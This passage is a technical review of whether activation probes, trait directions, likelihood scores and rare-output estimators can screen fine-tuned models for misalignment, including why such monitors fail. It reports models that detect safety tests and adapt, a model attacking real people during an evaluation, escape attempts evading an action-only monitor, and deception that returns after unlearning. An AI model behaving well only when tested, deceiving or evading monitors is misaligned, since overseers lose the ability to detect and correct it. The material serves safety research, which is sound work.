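Since AUROC can't detect the shift, Shire and Kim tested a check that can. They kept the benign prompts used to set the threshold, ran them through the new model, and estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of their scores. In the first group of updates, the check flagged 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and correctly cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on changes in AUROC flagged 1.9%. Resetting the threshold using the stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to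 between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average.

How far a model's activations have moved isn't a good substitute for this check. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four base models and applied them to eight models that developers had derived from those bases by further training. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test, and the size of the rotation didn't predict the change. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, so they partly measure alarming language.

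The opposite failure can occur when developers train a model to lower a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall during such training while the unwanted behavior persists. It proposes repeatedly refitting the probe on the current model's activations. Grading a few of the model's answers would show whether the behavior had changed.

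### Trait directions and personas

Resetting the threshold helps only if the direction still represents the same trait. Researchers usually compute trait directions while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed them while prompts told the model to adopt other personas. The direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, varied with the persona, and this variation corresponded to differences in how steering changed behavior and how well probes worked.

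An internal signal can stop matching behavior when the representation it measures moves. Suppose the direction for a trait turns by 60° when the persona changes. A shift of 1 along the new direction then registers as cos 60° = 0.5 along the old one, so the old direction underestimates the change by half. If the direction turns by more than 90°, the old one gives the wrong sign.

This complicates monitoring for emergent misalignment, where the edit may itself change the persona. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor worked well, which suggests that the original model's trait directions kept enough of their meaning in those training runs. However, the monitor also learned from graded checkpoints, so it could compensate for some change in the directions. The persona experiments changed only the prompt, so they don't show how far fine-tuning rotates a direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*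 (2026), an audit of open models using persona directions, leaves that question to future research. It reports one encouraging case, in which a direction taken from a related fine-tuned model worked where the standard method had failed to find one.

The most direct check is to recompute the direction in the edited model and measure its cosine similarity to the old one. This requires new contrasting examples, but if they are already labeled, no answers need to be graded. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that tracks how close a model is to its default assistant persona, which could serve as a shortcut. A large shift along this direction after an edit would be a reason to recompute the trait directions before relying on them.

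### Truth probes in a new context

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that a direction can reverse without any change to the weights. They fitted a probe on Gemma-3-27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. Telling the model that it is "opposite day" can easily make such a probe misclassify answers, so they included examples of this in the training data to make the probe more robust.

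They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, and tested the probe after each turn. It still worked on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. On questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, it began to score false answers above true ones. When the conversation was an argument between two models, the scores flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so tests on small models could easily miss it.

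The facts stayed the same, but the representation changed with the answers that suited the role. The signal therefore still matched the behavior, but the label "truth" no longer fit the signal. Similarly, steering with the same direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

An edit could make such a change permanent. *When role playing do models believe what they say* reports that emergent misalignment broadly shifts a model's representation of truth. The misaligned models stood by their misaligned claims about half the time when a user challenged them. A truth probe trained on the original model might then score some of those claims as true.

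Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates why a truth probe can reverse, using a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the value to an ally and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either one. With rivals they are always opposite, which means

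$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals detected the truth in the rival conversations with an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, so the model still encoded the true value. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, which on its own would suggest that the model had hidden or lost the information. The first probe had about twice as much training data, so its advantage may not come entirely from mixing the contexts.

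A developer can check the probe by training it, or at least testing it, on cases where the truth and the expected answer differ. This requires labeled examples of deception, which the developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying.

Refitting the probe after every change can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions to deceive, without changing its weights. For one instruction, a newly fitted probe and an older fixed one both classified conversations with allies perfectly, but on conversations with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. A developer who refitted the probe for each instruction would have seen a large change inside the model that the fixed probe didn't show. In another test, where the model had to work out the value for itself, the fixed probe fell to 0.282 and the refitted one reached 1.000. Reporting both scores at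 least shows when the probes disagree.

Steering with even the perfect probe had little effect on behavior, as with the accurate probes that failed to steer unedited models. Adding its direction made the reward-trained Gemma model truthful in at most two of 1,000 answers.

### Likelihoods of fixed answers

Scoring fixed responses avoids probes, but the scores can still differ from what the model writes. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They measured how strongly each model $M$ preferred a fixed misaligned answer to a fixed aligned one. This preference, $S_M$, is the log-probability margin that Nadaf used, but with each answer's log-probability averaged over its tokens. Fine-tuning changes $S_M$ by $\Delta S$. They also sampled answers and had a model grade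 them.

| Training data | Shift $\Delta S$, ten prompts | Misaligned answers, 168 prompts | Preference $S_M$, nine prompts | Misaligned answers, same nine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.290 | 26.8% | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial | 0.296 | 34.5% | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Sports | 0.290 | 27.3% | −0.022 | 41.7% |

The internal signals and the behavior both changed, but not in proportion. The shifts in the signals are almost identical, but the financial model gave misaligned answers nearly eight percentage points more often than the medical one. The mismatch is more striking in the last two columns because they use the same prompts. On average, the models had almost no preference between the two fixed answers, yet 39% to 51% of the answers they wrote were misaligned.

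Part of the explanation is that the averages hide variation between prompts. The medical model's preference ranged from −0.33 to +0.62, so it strongly favored the misaligned answer on some of them. A larger problem is that a comparison of two texts can't be converted into a rate of harmful answers. If both texts have 100 tokens, a shift of 0.29 per token multiplies the misaligned answer's probability relative to the aligned one by $e^{29}$, or about four trillion. But the rate also depends on every other harmful answer the model could write, and the fixed answers don't include those. The medical model also wrote all the fixed answers, so their wording may have suited it better than it suited the other two models.

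Haseeb and Tahir say that $S_M$ doesn't directly estimate misalignment in generated answers, but it may still be useful for comparisons. When they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in each model with those of the original, $S_M$ fell by 0.057, 0.120 and 0.100 for the medical, financial and sports models. Replacing five heads lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 16, 38 and 31 percentage points, so the models rank in the same order by both reductions. However, three models would match in this way by chance one time in six, and the two tests replaced different numbers of heads. To find out whether $S_M$ is usable, a developer would have to sample answers to the same prompts at several checkpoints and see whether $S_M$ and the rate of misaligned answers rise together.

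### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning usually changes a model's answers more than its internal signals. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 public models trained to forget a set of fictitious authors using eight methods. They chose prompts that pointed to an author without giving the name, and kept those where the model no longer produced the name. They then applied the *Jacobian lens*, a version of the logit lens that first multiplies the activation by a matrix approximating the average effect of the later layers. They counted the knowledge as accessible if part of the name appeared among the top ten tokens at any of the chosen layers.

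With $A$ for the share of prompts where this happened, their score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}$$

where "never trained" refers to a model that hadn't seen the authors. A score of 1 means that the knowledge is as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means it is as inaccessible as if the model had never learned it. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access than the never-trained model. The result depended heavily on the method, with medians from 0.00 to 1.00.

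Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how answers can change while the knowledge stays. Suppose that a direction $v$ in the last hidden activation carries the fact, and that the output matrix turns $v$ into the same number $\lambda$ for every token:

$$W_U(h + c\,v) = W_U h + c\,\lambda\,(1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

Moving along $v$ then raises all the logits equally, which doesn't change the probabilities. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 5 and 4. The model's output no longer contains any information about $v$, but anyone who reads the activation can still recover the fact.

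To look for such leftovers, they trained a new output layer for each layer of the unlearned models, using 80% of the material to be forgotten, and tested these output layers on the rest. The new output layers recovered information on three standard benchmarks. In one example, three unlearned models gave 2004, 2001 and 2000 for the year of an event, while the new output layer at layer 28 gave the right year, 2005, for each. A simpler check could have missed this, since one unlearning method had done well when other researchers tested it with linear probes on multiple-choice questions, but the trained output layers still extracted a lot of information from the model it produced. A decoder trained on part of the forgotten material may learn to guess the rest, so the fairest comparison is with the same decoder on a model that never saw any of that material.

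Unlearning doesn't always leave such traces. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), the internal signal and the behavior agreed. Editing deep layers left the targeted knowledge in place, but editing a better-chosen layer cut its recall under the logit lens to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi. Recall of the knowledge the model was supposed to keep stayed close to its earlier level.

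Whether a trace matters depends on what happens to the model next. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a selection of the unlearned models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70) and recovered more of the forgotten facts (0.35). Among models that had passed the behavioral test for forgetting, where a developer would most need the score, its correlation with the share of facts recovered was only 0.18. The score predicted which facts would return about as well as chance (AUROC 0.504). The researchers suggest that unlearning blocks a shared route to the facts instead of erasing them one by one, so reopening it for a few authors helps the model recall others.

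Behaviors removed by training can return just as easily. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a reasoning model, QwQ, that agreed with users' false claims under social pressure. One form of unlearning cut the share of answers flagged as deceptive to 1.1%, but ten training steps on examples of the old behavior raised it to 65.2%. Probes showed that the model still detected the pressure after unlearning, which had mostly added an opposing shift in the late layers. The harm probe result was similar, in that the prompts could still be told apart after the edit.

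Song and colleagues tried to remove the traces by training against the score itself. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten facts that returned after further training rose from 28% to 39%. Results on a separate test of how deeply the models had deleted the knowledge barely changed.

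## How far can these signals be trusted for safety screening?

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor has the best error rates of the checkpoint readings so far, missing 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagging 2.0% of safe ones. But the probability that a flagged checkpoint is dangerous also depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are.

### From error rates to decisions

If $\pi$ is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, the share of flags that are right is

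$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. Suppose a developer screens 10,000 checkpoints, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitor catches about 98 of them and misses two. It also flags 2.0% of the 9,900 safe ones, which makes 198 false alarms, so only a third of the flags are right. In the published test, where 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, about 98% of the flags were right.

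The table repeats this calculation for two other monitors from the same comparison.

| Monitor | Caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Flags that are right | Flags that were right in the published test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 98 | 198 | 33% | 98% |
| Seven traits, gradient boosting | 98 | 1,148 | 8% | 88% |
| "Evil persona" direction | 96 | 2,525 | 4% | 77% |

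The three monitors catch almost the same number of dangerous checkpoints, and all of them look usable in the published test. When dangerous checkpoints are rare, the false positive rate matters much more, and the persona monitor would flag a quarter of all checkpoints for further testing.

The absence of a flag is more informative than a flag. With the random forest, about two of the 9,700 unflagged checkpoints are dangerous, or one in 5,000, compared with one in 100 before screening. This estimate assumes that the monitor misses only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints. When the researchers applied the same monitor to one new model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint.

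### How much evidence is in 468 checkpoints?

The published 95% intervals are 0.4% to 3.6% for the miss rate and 0.4% to 4.4% for the false positive rate. If 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, 71% of flagged checkpoints would be dangerous at a false positive rate of 0.4%, and 18% would be at 4.4%.

The intervals are this wide because the 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs. Neighboring checkpoints are ten steps apart and share their training data and most of what the model has learned, so a monitor that is right about one is probably right about the next. If errors within a run have a correlation of $\rho$ and each run has $m$ checkpoints, then $n$ checkpoints carry about as much information as

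$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 13 checkpoints per run and a correlation of 0.5, 468 checkpoints are worth about 67.

Nghiem and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole runs when they computed the intervals. However, runs that differ only in their random seed also resemble each other. Three of the monitor's four misses were on Gemma with wrong professional advice, one in each of the three runs. Three of its five false alarms were on Llama with financial advice, again one per run. Since changing the seed mostly reproduced the same mistakes, the 36 runs are closer to 12 independent trials, one for each combination of model and dataset.

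Counting whole runs gives a better idea of how much remains unknown. The monitor raised an alarm at some point in all 24 runs that became dangerous and in none of the 12 that stayed safe. However, a monitor with a miss rate of $p$ would catch all of $n$ independent dangerous runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate, which is 12% for 24 runs. The same calculation for the 12 safe runs gives an upper bound of 22% on the false alarm rate. If one run in 100 were dangerous and the false alarm rate were 22%, only about 4% of the flagged runs would be dangerous.

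### Errors in the labels

These calculations treat the "dangerous" labels as correct, but each label is based on only 72 answers, and five misaligned answers are enough to exceed the 6% threshold. The behavioral test would wrongly label a model with a true misalignment rate of 3% as dangerous about 6.5% of the time, and would miss a model with a true rate of 10% about 14% of the time. Near the threshold, the test's error rates are therefore higher than those published for the monitor, and some of the monitor's apparent mistakes may be the test's.

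The labels also depend on how researchers define misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) point out that measured rates change with the choice of questions, judge and scoring thresholds. They scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, using 3,202 test items on eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often differed widely in which behaviors had changed. A monitor that predicted only the overall rate, even perfectly, would miss these differences.

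### What a clean sample rules out

The same equation applies to a behavioral evaluation. If none of $n$ independent answers is bad, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 300 clean answers rule out only rates above 1%. A model that gives bad answers 0.3% of the time would pass such a test about 41% of the time, and would then give about 3,000 of them in a million conversations. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean answers.

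The answers also have to be independent and come from the prompts that matter. Ten answers to each of 30 questions are less informative than one answer to each of 300, because a model that answers those 30 safely may still fail on others.

Sampling requires few answers when the rate of interest is high. Seventy-two clean answers rule out rates above about 4%, which is enough for the monitor's 6% threshold. Rare behavior requires far more answers, so an internal signal that takes little compute would be most valuable there. But the monitor's labels contain no information about behavior that rare. To calibrate the monitor in the same way for a rate of one in 10,000, a developer would need around 30,000 answers at each of a model's 156 calibration checkpoints, or almost five million in total.

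### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the general problem. When a behavior is much rarer than one in $n$, a sample of size $n$ almost always contains no cases, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. They studied a simple version, in which the model always outputs its most likely next token, and estimated how often this is a particular token over random prompts.

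One method splits each final-layer activation into the part that favors a chosen token and the remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder. A thousand real activations yield a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the real activations did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't generally true.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared it with a method that reaches the rare event in stages. Their method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this until some copies produce the token. If one in ten activations passes at each of six stages, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

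Both methods were tested on tokens with known probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The older method's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The newer method was less biased, but its errors varied more between tokens and some of its estimates were far too low. Methods that search through prompts instead of activations often returned zero. For safety screening, the older method's bias may be preferable, since an overestimate leads to extra testing while an underestimate hides a risk. But the tests used models with one, two or four layers, and the target was always a single token, so the results don't yet extend to behaviors like deception.

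Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harmful answers from models of ordinary size. They steer the model toward harmful answers, sample from the steered version, and correct for the steering by weighting each answer:

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{steered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if a judge model labels answer $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. If 200 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and the steered model was 4,000 times as likely as the original to produce each of them, the estimate is 200 / (500 × 4,000), or one in 10,000. Without steering, 500 samples would probably contain no harmful answers, which would rule out only rates above 0.6%.

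This is a good use of an internal direction because the estimate is still right on average, though noisier, when the direction represents harm poorly. The main danger is that the steered model may rarely give the kinds of harmful answers the original would, and a limited sample would then usually underestimate the risk. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from a similar one. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of that request, the highest estimate was 28%, for a prompt asking for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

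Jones and colleagues extrapolate from tested prompts to untested ones. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the behavior, fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale, and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten for 86% of the misuse cases. In their main tests, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did. Most also used the probability of one fixed harmful answer instead of sampled answers.

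### What calibration costs

Calibrating the misalignment monitor for one model required 11,232 answers, 72 from each of 156 checkpoints. A judge model graded each answer twice, once for alignment and once for coherence. If a developer instead sampled that many answers from a single checkpoint and found none misaligned, this would rule out misalignment rates above about 0.03%.

Whether calibration is worthwhile depends on how many checkpoints the developer will screen. The table is based on the assumptions that 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, the published error rates hold, and the developer runs the full 72-answer test on every flagged checkpoint.

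| Checkpoints to screen | Answers without the monitor | Answers with the monitor, including calibration | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 (20 runs) | 18,720 | about 11,800 | 37% |
| 10,000 (about 770 runs) | 720,000 | about 32,500 | 95% |

The savings are large for a company that fine-tunes the same model hundreds of times in similar ways. They shrink if the company has to recalibrate for a new model or training method.

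Checking that the monitor still works takes more grading. Testing a random sample of unflagged checkpoints is a weak check if only 1% of all checkpoints are dangerous. If the monitor missed half of those, about one in 200 unflagged checkpoints would be dangerous, and a sample of 300 would include none of them 22% of the time. A developer would learn more by deliberately training some dangerous models and seeing whether the monitor catches them, although these may be easier to catch than models that became dangerous by accident.

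### Models that suspect a test

All of these sampling methods assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested.

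Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but the possible effect is large. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, testers will see harmful answers in 0.4% of tests, and a sample of 300 tests will have a 30% chance of containing none. More samples would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

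Bad behavior in a test is still informative. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

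Good behavior in tests is harder to interpret than bad behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models did better in such tests. The models may have been trained better, or they may have been aware that they were being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behavior in tests, so more tests of the same kind can't settle the question.

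Reading a model's written reasoning is one way around this, but that is also becoming less reliable. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for previously tested models. It also reports that, in the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of the rounds.

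Internal signals could help because they don't depend on what the model writes. Nghiem and colleagues give this as a reason for using activations instead of answers. A model that has learned to behave well in tests may still show the changes training made to its activations, and a monitor could detect these while the model processes ordinary prompts about holidays or software.

The monitor learned what counts as dangerous from a behavioral test. If a calibration model hides its misbehavior, the test labels it safe, and the regression learns to treat its activations as a sign of safety. The published error rates come from the same test, so they can't reveal this problem. Some of the 115 prompts, such as one about whether it is ethical to use AI in hiring decisions, could also look like tests. Nghiem and colleagues say that their results don't cover models that behave differently when they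 detect signs of an evaluation.

One partial solution is to use models that researchers have trained to behave well in tests and misbehave in use. Each model's label then comes from how it was trained. If a monitor detected these models without being calibrated on similar ones, that would be useful evidence that it can be trusted, though a model that learned to hide its behavior on its own might have different internal signals. The monitor also couldn't be used in training, since training a model to satisfy a monitor can make the monitor's readings stop tracking behavior.

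### Three uses in screening

The least demanding use of these signals is deciding which checkpoints to evaluate. Nghiem and colleagues propose their monitor as a "canary" that triggers behavioral testing. A false alarm means grading 72 answers unnecessarily. A miss during training may be harmless if the developer fully tests the final model regardless of what the monitor shows. The developer needs evidence that the monitor works on the same model, training method and kind of data, and should recheck its threshold after any update to the model. Existing results come close to providing this evidence for short LoRA runs on four models.

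A flag from the monitor adds less evidence to a behavioral evaluation if the two tend to make the same mistakes. On the published figures, a flag multiplies the odds that a checkpoint is dangerous by 0.982 / 0.020, or about 49. If the evaluation alone suggested a 50% chance of danger, a flag would raise it to 98%, but only if the monitor's errors were independent of the evaluation's. They probably aren't, because the monitor learned from the evaluation.

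To find out what the monitor adds, researchers could take checkpoints with the same test result, such as no misaligned answers out of 72, and sample thousands more answers from each. If the checkpoints with higher monitor readings misbehave more often, the signal provides information that the original test didn't. The same experiment would show whether the persona feature that grew in OpenAI's models before any misalignment appeared was an early warning or a false alarm. Developers may also want to use activations to explain why a model misbehaves, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that such causal claims are only suggestive.

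Nobody has the evidence needed to replace evaluation with these signals. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous runs, researchers would need to test it on about 300 independent dangerous runs, and it would have to catch them all. The runs would have to cover the models and training methods the developer uses, as well as hidden triggers and models that behave well only in tests. The main test of the best monitor had 24 dangerous runs, from two datasets of bad advice.

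Developers' published practices still rely mainly on behavior. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to search for misbehavior. This summary doesn't mention activations, although monitoring during training could include them. AISI says that one advanced AI agent typically reviews another's actions and written reasoning, and finds that other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new, and that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of how effective they are or where they fail.
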